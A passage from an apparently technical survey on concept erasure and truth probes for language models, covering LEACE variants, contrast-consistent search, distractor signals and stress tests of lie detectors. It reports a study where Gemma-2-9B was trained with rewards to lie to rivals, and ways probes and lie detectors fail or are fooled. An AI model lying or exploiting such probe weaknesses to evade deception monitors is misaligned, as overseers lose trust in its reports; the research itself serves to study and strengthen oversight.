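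SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE, so an unpenalised linear probe retrained after either edit gives the same predictions. In He and colleagues' X-ray experiments, retrained linear classifiers after the two edits differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC. SPLINCE can help if the probe is trained with a penalty, because the penalty discourages the large weights needed to amplify a shrunken signal. It can also help if the researcher applies an existing probe without retraining it. The conditional leakage remains in both cases, because SPLINCE keeps the token guarded overall.

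### What task-conditional LEACE gives up

He and colleagues propose a different goal for erasure, which is to remove the differences between Yes texts and No texts among questions with the same correct answer. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, makes this comparison separately for each correct answer, so with two possible correct answers there are at most two directions to remove. The result is a single affine edit. Fitting it requires knowing each text's answer token and correct answer, but it can then be applied without either label.

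In the toy example, questions with the same correct answer differ only in $t$, so the edit removes $t$ and keeps $u$. The AUROC for the correct answer stays at 0.92. However, the activations are no longer guarded overall. Because $u$ tracks the correct answer and the model is usually right, $u$ still predicts the token with an AUROC of 0.84, though not among questions with the same correct answer.

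Task-conditional LEACE seems the better choice for a truth probe, because a probe that detects the correct answer should agree with a model that is usually right. On the X-rays, it cut the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 with almost no change in conditional leakage. On the faces, it helped mainly when the correlation was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlation, it removed about two thirds of the loss on pairs of images that differed in the hidden attribute. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

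This method needs enough examples of each combination of answer token and truth, but a good model gives few wrong answers. With 1,600 answers at 90% accuracy, only 160 mistakes are available for estimating how right and wrong answers differ. The method also doesn't prevent a nonlinear classifier from recovering the removed signal.

Conditional erasure also can't recover a truth signal that never existed. Perhaps the model got its ten questions wrong because it never learned the answers, and the activations contain nothing about the correct answer beyond the answer the model gave. The probe's original AUROC of 0.9 then came entirely from the token, and erasure should reduce it to 0.5. A simpler check, which needs no erasure, is to take only the texts where the model answered Yes and test whether the probe ranks the correct ones above the mistakes.

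### Other erasers at 90% agreement

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures conditional leakage for a wider range of methods. In two of its datasets, the task label and the unwanted label agree in exactly 90% of the training examples, as in the central example. In one, the task label is whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the unwanted label is the author's dialect. In the other, the task label is whether a comment is toxic, and the unwanted label is whether it refers to gender or sexual orientation.

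They tuned each method so that a linear classifier for the unwanted label had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each value of the label) below 55% over the whole dataset. They then trained a separate linear classifier within each task class. The table gives the balanced accuracy of these separate classifiers, where chance is 50%.

| Edit | Dialect, within task classes | Gender reference, within task classes |
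|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| INLP | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| LEACE | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| SPLINCE | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Obliviator | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| KRaM | 61.8% | 61.4% |

Every method left a linear signal within the classes, including the two nonlinear ones at the bottom. Erasure can also greatly reduce task accuracy for some groups, though the effect varies a lot between datasets. On photographs of birds whose background matched the species in 95% of training images, erasing the background with LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%. For the tweets, worst-group accuracy rose from 39% to about 50%.

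Pont and Garth propose training a small neural network to separate the task from the unwanted label before erasure. With this step, LEACE's worst-group accuracy on the birds rose to 74.5%, and the leakage within classes for gender references fell from 66.7% to 55.1%, but nonlinear attackers recovered about as much as before. Another drawback for truth probes is that the network, like any nonlinear encoder trained with truth labels, may compute the truth itself.

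### Erasing one kind of truth damages others

An edit that removes part of the truth signal may harm a probe more than its score on the original dataset shows. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied this by erasing the truth signal itself. They wrote or collected true and false examples of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Before erasure, linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among all five. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

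They then used LEACE to remove the truth label for one kind and trained new probes on the edited activations. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance. Probes for the other four still worked almost perfectly on their own kind. On other kinds, some still worked well and others failed completely, depending on which kind the researchers had erased and which they had trained on.

Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions. Some are shared by all kinds of statement, some are specific to one kind, and most are shared by a few. If so, erasing a direction removes the connection between the kinds that share it, but each kind keeps its other directions. Some of the unevenness may also be noise. Each kind apart from ethics had about 1,200 examples, and the activations have 8,192 coordinates, so LEACE can only roughly estimate what to remove.

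The experiment did not erase an answer token, but its result applies to any edit that also removes some of the truth signal. The probe may still score well on the questions used for training but no longer transfer to other datasets. Testing it only on held-out questions from the same dataset would not reveal this.

### When truth and the prescribed answer always agree

As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, $\beta$ approaches 1. At 100%, two of the four rows in the first table are empty because there are no mistakes. Task-conditional LEACE then has no different tokens to compare, since all questions with the same correct answer have the same token. Ordinary LEACE removes all linear information about the correct answer, because the correct answer and the token are the same label.

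Jayabahu calls this situation perfect aliasing and studies it in a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, using the activation just before the answer. In these conversations, the true bit always equals the answer the rules prescribe, so training a probe to predict the truth uses the same data, and produces the same probe, as training it to predict the prescribed answer.

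Conversations with rivals separate the two labels, since the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. For a fixed set of scores $s$, swapping the labels swaps the positive and negative examples, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_0 = s_1) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the scores of random examples whose true bits are 1 and 0. The two AUROCs add up to one whatever the probe has learned. A truth probe that scores 0.2 on deceptive examples is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.8.

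A probe can score below chance even when the truth is still decodable from the model's activations, so a low score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, using the same activations, had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit.

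The mixed training set was about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe might be detecting a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a variant where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

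Even with perfect aliasing, a probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Probes trained only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same activations, one trained on ally conversations with the same prompt and the other on ally conversations with a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The researcher could not have determined from the ally data which probe to trust.

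Only examples where the prescribed answer differs from the truth can separate the two signals. If half the training conversations are with rivals, to whom the model lies, the prescribed answer no longer predicts the truth, so erasing it need not remove the truth as well. But this requires labelled examples of the model lying, and there may be none for a model that nobody has yet caught in a lie.

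## Has erasing the answer token improved published truth probes?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train the same truth probe with and without erasing the answer token and compare the two on new data. The closest evidence comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that finds a truth direction without true/false labels. CCS depends on erasing the token because its training objective does not favor truth. But erasing the token leaves behind another kind of signal that can mislead the probe just as badly as the token can.

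### A truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from contrast pairs. They record the last-token activation for the half of each pair that ends in Yes and for the half that ends in No. A linear probe gives each half a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the Yes half and $p^-$ for the No half. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

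$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for an answer and its opposite. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards pushing one of the probabilities towards zero. To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and chooses Yes if the average is above 0.5.

The loss is the same for a good probe and for one that gets every answer backwards. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, so they used labels in evaluation but not in training.

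A probe that uses only the answer token can also bring both terms of this loss to zero, by outputting 1 for every Yes half and 0 for every No half. It then answers Yes to every question. On unedited activations, this is probably the easiest solution to find, since the token is the most obvious difference between the halves. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which trains CCS probes on recent tasks, likewise attributes most of the difference before normalisation to the appended token.

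### Subtracting two means

Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations first. They compute the mean activation $\mu^+$ of all the Yes halves and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the No halves, and subtract each from its own group:

$$\tilde h^+ = h^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h^- = h^- - \mu^-.$$

This edit linearly erases answer-token identity, because both groups now have a mean of zero and linear guardedness requires only that their means be equal. It is oracle LEACE without the final step of adding back the overall mean. That step shifts every activation by the same amount, so omitting it makes no difference to a probe with an adjustable constant.

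Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, and left one model out of the averages because its training data included most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. More than half of CCS's four-point gain over the models' own answers came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%.

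Every CCS score here includes the normalisation, so they don't show how much it helped. They give some evidence that the probe wasn't just detecting the answer word. A probe trained on Amazon reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the answers, averaged 71.8% when transferred to the other datasets, some of which used different answer words.

A simpler method did almost as well, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, which is their top principal component. So the elaborate loss doesn't seem to matter much, and the accuracy probably comes mostly from the pairs and the normalisation.

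### When most of the answers are Yes

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the normalisation depends on this balance. If Yes is usually correct, the Yes halves of the pairs are mostly true, and subtracting their mean removes part of the truth signal along with the token's signal.

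Suppose a probe has found the right direction, and a question's score is the probe's value on the Yes half minus its value on the No half. Before normalisation, the score averages +2 when Yes is correct and −2 when No is correct, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Normalisation subtracts the dataset's average score from each question's score.

| Questions where Yes is correct | Average score, Yes correct | Average score, No correct | Accuracy |
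|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 98% |
| 70% | 1.2 | −2.8 | 92% |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 50% |

At 90%, the probe does much worse than always answering Yes. The only problem in this example is a misplaced threshold, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUROC.

Results can be worse on real data. On IMDb, which contains positive and negative film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80, which suggests that training also found a worse direction. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, performance did not fall much until about 10/90. A researcher could restore the balance by dropping some questions, but that requires knowing the correct answers, and CCS was supposed to work without them.

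This matters for safety uses because the answers to the interesting questions may be very unbalanced. The post's example is asking whether each of a model's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, and the answer is hopefully almost always no.

### Bananas and sheds

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection by proving that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ answers each question with $h$, and its loss is exactly zero because the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero.

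A second theorem starts from any existing probe and constructs another with the same loss and whatever answers one likes. It uses a corrected version of the loss, since the original slightly favours low probabilities. (A probe that has to give the same output every time does best at 0.4, not 0.5.)

The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent these solutions, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews. Each contrast pair consisted of two prompts containing the same review, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of both prompts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

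The probes identified sentiment well without the extra words "banana" and "shed", but adding the words reduced their accuracy to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy, as did the principal-component method and a clustering method.

The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, CCS probes for Chinchilla sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the extra word, while the two simpler methods identified the correct answer well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected, but some of its CCS probes still found the extra word.

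Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would add these words to a real dataset. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes for Chinchilla mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

### Why the extra word survives the normalisation

The banana result seems impossible at first. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detects "banana" gives them the same probability. If that probability is 1, the first term of the loss is 1, its maximum value.

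The probe must therefore read a combination of the extra word and the answer, namely their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. If we code each as +1 or −1, their product carries the same information. Let $t$ be +1 for Yes and −1 for No (here, "positive" and "negative"), and let $d$ be +1 for banana and −1 for shed. Suppose the activation contains $t$, $d$ and the product $td$.

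With equal numbers of bananas and sheds, the Yes halves have a mean of (1, 0, 0) and the No halves have a mean of (−1, 0, 0). The product averages to zero within each group because it is +1 for half the texts and −1 for the other half.

| Text ends in | Activation $(t, d, td)$ | After normalisation | Probe that reads $td$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| No, banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 |
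| Yes, shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | 0 |
| No, shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 1 |

Normalisation sets the first number to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. A probe that uses the third number gives opposite outputs for the two halves of every pair, so its loss is zero. It outputs Yes for every question with a banana and No for every question with a shed.

The same table shows that the normalised activations still contain information about the token. No affine predictor can recover it from them, but a nonlinear one can recover it every time by multiplying the last two numbers, since $d \times td = t$.

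More thorough erasure wouldn't be a simple fix, because truth has the same form as the distractor. Let $c$ be +1 if the correct answer is Yes and −1 if it is No, so that a text's truth value is the product $tc$. If the activation stores $td$ along a direction $v$ and $tc$ along a direction $u$, subtracting the No half of a pair from the Yes half gives

$$2d\,v + 2c\,u.$$

The plain banana signal cancels because it is the same in both halves of the pair. Two terms remain, one for the extra word and one for the correct answer. We want the second, but nothing in the mathematics singles it out, and the principal-component method picks whichever varies more. Removing every product involving the answer token would remove the truth signal too.

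Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes might detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believes. That match is another product of this kind.

### Do models really store such products?

This explanation requires the model to store the product of "banana" and "positive" in a linearly readable way, which is an odd thing to compute. But according to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the XOR of two features are common in language models.

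One of those experiments closely matches the CCS normalisation. It used statements about cities and their negations, half prefixed with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of the name and the negation, although it has no obvious use in the model. Subtracting the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately made negation itself unreadable, but probes could still read the XOR.

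If these directions were as strong as those for ordinary features, most linear probes should fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect a feature $a$ using only texts where another feature $b$ is +1. In those texts $a$ and $ab$ are identical, so the probe gives them equal weight. In texts where $b$ is −1, they have opposite signs and cancel, so the probe does no better than chance. Yet probes usually transfer at least partly. For example, a probe trained to detect true statements after "Alice:" also worked after "Bob:".

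The products are probably there but weaker. *Compressed Computation* gives an example from a small network trained to compute whether both inputs in a pair are on. A linear readout can recover either a single input or the XOR of two, but the weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall. A penalty on large weights would therefore push a probe towards the single input.

That protection doesn't help CCS much. Normalisation removes the answer token, and the loss rules out features that are the same in both halves of a pair, such as the plain banana signal. This leaves only products of the token and another feature. Truth is one of these products, so a distractor only has to be stronger than truth rather than stronger than an ordinary feature.

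It is still unclear why models store these products. Storing $a$, $b$ and $ab$ would let later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum, which could be useful when the required function can't be determined in advance. Or the products may be a side effect of other computations. When a text ends in Yes or No, one such product is clearly useful because it encodes whether the answer is right.

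### Normalising within clusters

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove the distractor as well as the answer token. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and then apply the CCS normalisation separately within each cluster.

Averaging the halves cancels everything that changes sign between them, including the token, the truth value and the product $td$. The banana signal $d$ remains, so the algorithm can separate the banana group from the shed group. Within the banana group, $d$ is always +1, so $td$ equals $t$, and subtracting the group's Yes mean and No mean removes both. The truth signal remains as long as the correct answers in each group are a mix of Yes and No.

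The study repeated the random-word and Alice experiments on IMDb with Mistral-7B. It applied the ordinary normalisation to the test data in every case, so the gains come from a better probe direction.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
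| Logistic regression with truth labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

This is the best published evidence that removing a nuisance signal more thoroughly can improve a truth probe. But both versions erase the answer token, so the improvement comes from removing the token's product with the distractor. The last row also shows that truth was already linearly readable. A probe trained on labels isn't misled by these signals here because the extra word was chosen at random, so neither $d$ nor $td$ predicts which texts are true.

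Laurito and colleagues also found that some of the original effects were weaker. Only a few of the CCS probes for Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, though probes for other models often did. In a further experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice's opinion was only implied, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result on any of the three models they tried.

Cluster-Norm made almost no difference when scores depended on the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful professor. With Cluster-Norm, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. There was no distractor to remove, and the prompt seems to have changed how well the activations represented truth.

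The method also risks removing the truth signal. Averaging a pair cancels the truth value $tc$ but not the correct answer $c$. In a film review, the correct answer is the review's sentiment, which the model could easily represent in both halves of the pair. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, every question in a group would have the same correct answer, and normalising within the groups would remove truth completely, as in the last row of the imbalance table. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information related to knowledge, though they say this may need further investigation. Their scores suggest that the assumption was roughly true for these data.

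*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives a way to detect such problems before trusting a probe. It replaces the CCS loss with an eigenvalue problem. The eigenvalues indicate how well the contrast pairs isolate a single feature that differs between the two halves of each pair. Datasets that failed to isolate exactly one such feature could explain much of the variation in CCS's performance.

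### Token, truth and correct answer

The relation between the three quantities limits what any method can achieve by erasing the token. Since a text's truth value is $s = tc$, and each quantity is +1 or −1, we also have

$$t = s \times c.$$

If both truth and the correct answer can be recovered from the edited activations, the token can be too, even if no trace of the word remains.

The same holds approximately when neither is perfectly readable. Suppose one classifier gets truth wrong in a share $e_s$ of texts and another gets the correct answer wrong in a share $e_c$. Multiplying their outputs gives the right token whenever both are right, so

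$$\text{token accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - e_s - e_c.$$

With 95% accuracy on truth and 90% on the correct answer, an attacker can recover the token at least 85% of the time.

If erasure is complete on balanced pairs, no attacker can recover the answer token with more than 50% accuracy. The error rates for predicting truth and the correct answer from the edited activations must then sum to at least 0.5 ($e_s + e_c \ge 0.5$). If a truth probe is 95% accurate, the correct answer can be read with at most 55% accuracy. Likewise, if the correct answer is still readable with 90% accuracy, no truth probe can exceed 60%.

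Losing the information about truth would defeat the purpose of probing, but losing the correct answer would matter little, because a researcher can work it out from the truth probe's output and the token in the text.

Linear erasure can keep both $s$ and $c$, because on balanced pairs LEACE can remove only the token's own direction. A nonlinear attacker can still recover the token by multiplying $s$ and $c$.

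That leakage can be harmless. If the edited activation contains only $s$ and $c$, a linear probe trained on truth labels puts all its weight on $s$, because $c$ doesn't help to predict truth in balanced data. The probe doesn't use the token, even though the attacker recovers it every time. The attacker also recovers it every time in the banana example, where the same leftover signal can ruin a CCS probe. The attacker's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the leakage will harm a probe.

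The limit depends on each token having a fixed meaning. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu drew two new letters for every conversation and told the model which letter stood for which value. Knowing the correct answer and whether a reply was true would then be enough to infer which value the reply gave, but not which letter it used, so an edit could remove the letter completely without changing the truth signal. The two signals did seem separable. In one Mistral-7B model, a final-layer probe identified the letter the model was supposed to give with an AUROC of 0.975, and another identified the true value with an AUROC of 1.000. Random letters also make the token useless as a shortcut, so erasing it may be unnecessary.

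### VINC-S, and the experiment nobody has run

In 2023 a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere built VINC-S, a successor to CCS. It uses several paraphrases of each contrast pair to find a direction with four properties. Scores along that direction should vary a lot between questions, stay the same across paraphrases, move in opposite directions for the two halves of a pair, and separate true from false on any available labelled examples. Each property has an adjustable weight, and the best direction is the top eigenvector of a single matrix. The team used LEACE to erase information about which half of the pair and which paraphrase each activation came from.

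They tested it on the Alice and Bob models of Mallen and colleagues. They trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's truthful contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's contexts. Averaged over all layers, with the paraphrases in a standard template, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648. A difference-in-means probe scored 0.63, and the principal-component method scored 0.611.

EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The advantage is small, and 0.648 is the best result from a search over many settings. The test also somewhat disadvantaged all the methods, because the training activations came from the answer token, while the models had been fine-tuned only up to the end of the prompt.

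These scores don't show whether the erasure helped, because both baselines are special cases of VINC-S with some of the weights set to zero, and EleutherAI reports no comparison with and without LEACE. The effect may also be small, because the final score subtracts one half of the pair from the other, which turns any fixed contribution from the token into a constant. The terms for variation and opposite movement are covariances, which already ignore the mean of each half. The erasure could still matter if it removes a direction that carries other information, which could make the probe better or worse.

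There is even less evidence on adversarial training. There appears to be no published study that trains an adversary with gradient reversal to hide the answer token, checks the result with new attackers, and then tests a truth probe on the edited activations. The closest study is by Ravichander and colleagues, who tried to hide an irrelevant letter from a sentence encoder to find out whether the encoder needed it for its task. They did not train a truth probe.

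The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It needs one set of contrast pairs, a frozen model and the same linear probe trained on three versions of the activations: unedited, edited with LEACE, and edited by a linear encoder trained against an adversary. Training on data where the answer token predicts truth, then testing on data where it doesn't, would show whether either edit stops the probe from relying on the token. A fourth probe, trained on unedited activations from balanced data, would show whether erasing the token has any benefit over choosing the questions more carefully.

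## Does lower leakage make a truth probe more trustworthy?

An attacker's accuracy doesn't show whether leakage will harm a truth probe, so a researcher also needs to know whether the probe's score changes when the nuisance signal changes but the truth doesn't. An edit that lowers leakage can make the score depend more on the signal. But lower leakage tends to help when using the signal would help the probe fit its training data.

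### Present but ignored

A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w\cdot h + b$. Let $\delta$ be the change in the mean activation when the token switches from No to Yes and the truth value stays the same. The average score then changes by $w\cdot\delta$. An attacker's success at recovering the token depends on how large $\delta$ is compared with the noise, not on the probe's weights. The probe ignores the token on average whenever $w$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, which in a 4,096-dimensional space still leaves 4,095 dimensions for $w$.

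Sometimes a probe needs the nuisance signal in order to cancel it out. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two numbers, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the wanted signal and $d$ is a nuisance. Let $s$ be +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, let $d$ be +1 for Yes and −1 for No, and let all four combinations be equally common. The score $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$, so it separates true from false texts perfectly and doesn't change with the token. If a researcher deletes $x_2$ because it reveals the token, only $x_1$ is left, and a probe can't distinguish true texts with No from false texts with Yes, because $x_1$ is 0 for both.

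| Numbers kept | Best attacker's accuracy on the token | Probe's AUROC for truth | Effect of the token on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% | 1 | None |
| $x_1$ only | 75% | 0.875 | As large as the effect of truth |

The probe gets worse even though leakage falls. LEACE would avoid this mistake, because it removes the direction in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and leaves $x_1 - x_2$. The example also shows that a large weight on a nuisance coordinate isn't evidence that the probe relies on the nuisance, since the weight may cancel the nuisance in another coordinate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that can detect the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately.

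### When lower leakage helps

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied leakage in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, together with a second classifier that predicted the patient's age. They used the second classifier's gradient to strengthen the age information in the network to varying degrees, or reversed the gradient to weaken it. They then measured how much the network's error rates varied with age.

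In one version of the training data, age was made a strong predictor of the disease. Networks trained on that version were clearly fairer when they had less age information, with a rank correlation of 0.67, and gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced performance. In a balanced version, the amount of age information was not significantly related to fairness.

They also compared networks from which age could be predicted about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data. Balancing the data therefore reduced this difference far more than gradient reversal did, even though it left the age information in place.

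*Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) reports that, on the Adult dataset of census records, representations that leaked more information about a sensitive attribute led to more discriminatory classifications.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used an edit much like oracle LEACE to remove 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the activations of six image models. After each removal, they retrained a linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and recorded the drop in AUROC. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

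The strength of the association between attribute and finding explained about half the variation in these drops. We would expect this if classifiers use only signals that predict their label. But erasing a correlated attribute can also remove part of the finding itself, as happened with the chest tubes, so the drops don't measure only how much the classifier relies on the attribute.

### Less leakage, more bias in particle physics

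In *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, Pan (2026) tested the assumption that a cleaner representation gives a more reliable final estimate. Physicists often estimate how much of a signal their data contain by fitting histograms of a classifier's scores. The estimate is biased if the detector behaves in a way the fit doesn't allow for.

Pan trained networks to recognise jets of particles produced by top quarks. The two-channel version has a physics channel, which supplies the classifier's score, and a nuisance channel meant to hold information about detector conditions. Gradient reversal discourages the physics channel from encoding those conditions. Pan measured leakage as how well a new classifier can recognise top quarks from the nuisance channel alone. Pan fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on unused data, with three random seeds.

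| Seed | Change in leakage (AUROC) | Bias, one shared representation | Bias, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | −0.336 | 0.0134 | 0.0224 |
| 42 | −0.319 | 0.0048 | 0.0146 |
| 43 | −0.318 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 |

Leakage fell sharply in all three runs, and the networks recognised top quarks almost as well as before, but the bias rose in two of them. In earlier development runs, the rank correlation between leakage and bias across 18 models was only 0.036.

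This only partly carries over to truth probes. Pan measured how much of the wanted signal leaked into the nuisance channel, whereas erasure for a truth probe is meant to remove a nuisance signal from the features the probe uses. The final estimate came from the physics channel, so it isn't very surprising that cleaning the nuisance channel didn't improve it. Three runs on one task also can't establish a general rule.

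Pan's suggested explanation applies more widely. A leakage score averages over all the data, while the bias can depend on small distortions among the few events with the highest scores. A lie detector that flags only extreme scores has the same weakness. Suppose its scores for honest statements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the text ends in Yes and 1.1 when it ends in No. The best attacker could guess the token from the score with only 52% accuracy. But if the detector flags scores above 3, it flags honest texts ending in No 2.4 times as often as those ending in Yes.

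### Removing one shortcut can expose another

A nuisance signal that predicts the label in the training data is often called a shortcut. Most datasets contain several, and erasing the answer token removes only one of them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out what happens to a linear classifier when a researcher neutralises some shortcuts and leaves the rest.

In Alavi's model, the truth feature and each shortcut match the label with some probability $p$, independently of one another given the label. Logistic regression gives each of them a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the truth feature is right about a text, the classifier is also right if the total weight of the truth feature and the shortcuts that agree with it exceeds the total weight of the shortcuts that disagree. Randomising a shortcut in the training data reduces its weight to zero. Task-conditional LEACE would have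 the same effect in this model, because it would delete only that shortcut's coordinate.

Suppose truth has a strength of 2, the answer token 1.5, and a second shortcut 3.

| Text | Nothing removed | Token removed | Second shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token agrees with truth, second shortcut disagrees | 0.5, right | −1, wrong | 3.5, right |
| Both shortcuts disagree with truth | −2.5, wrong | −1, wrong | 0.5, right |

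Removing the token makes the classifier fail on texts it used to get right, because the token had been helping to offset the other shortcut. Alavi proves that the worst case never gets worse, and here it improves from −2.5 to −1. The last column shows that not every shortcut has to be removed. The classifier gets every kind of text right once truth outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

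In simulations, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy when Alavi neutralised one more shortcut. Deep image classifiers also showed the predicted pattern. The theory is less accurate when the intervention is incomplete. When Alavi randomised the shortcuts in only half the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### Making truth and the shortcut disagree

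A more direct way to measure a probe's reliance on a shortcut is to test it on texts where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A probe that depends on the shortcut will score below 0.5 on these texts, whereas deleting telltale words from the test data only removes the shortcut.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reverses three signals that usually accompany truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model takes a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and the conversation so far consists mostly of wrong answers. A wrong answer to the next question is then more probable than the right one.
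- **Persona belief.** The system prompt introduces a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the incorrect one in square brackets. Other examples swap the brackets, so the type of bracket alone doesn't give the answer away.

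The researchers applied these tests to probes from earlier work, including a standard truth probe, which is a logistic regression on the last token of simple statements, and their negations, about cities and Spanish words. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.982 for likelihood, 0.621 for persona belief and 0.070 for compliance. The compliance score means that in 93% of pairs, the probe ranked an incorrect answer that obeyed the format higher than a correct one that didn't.

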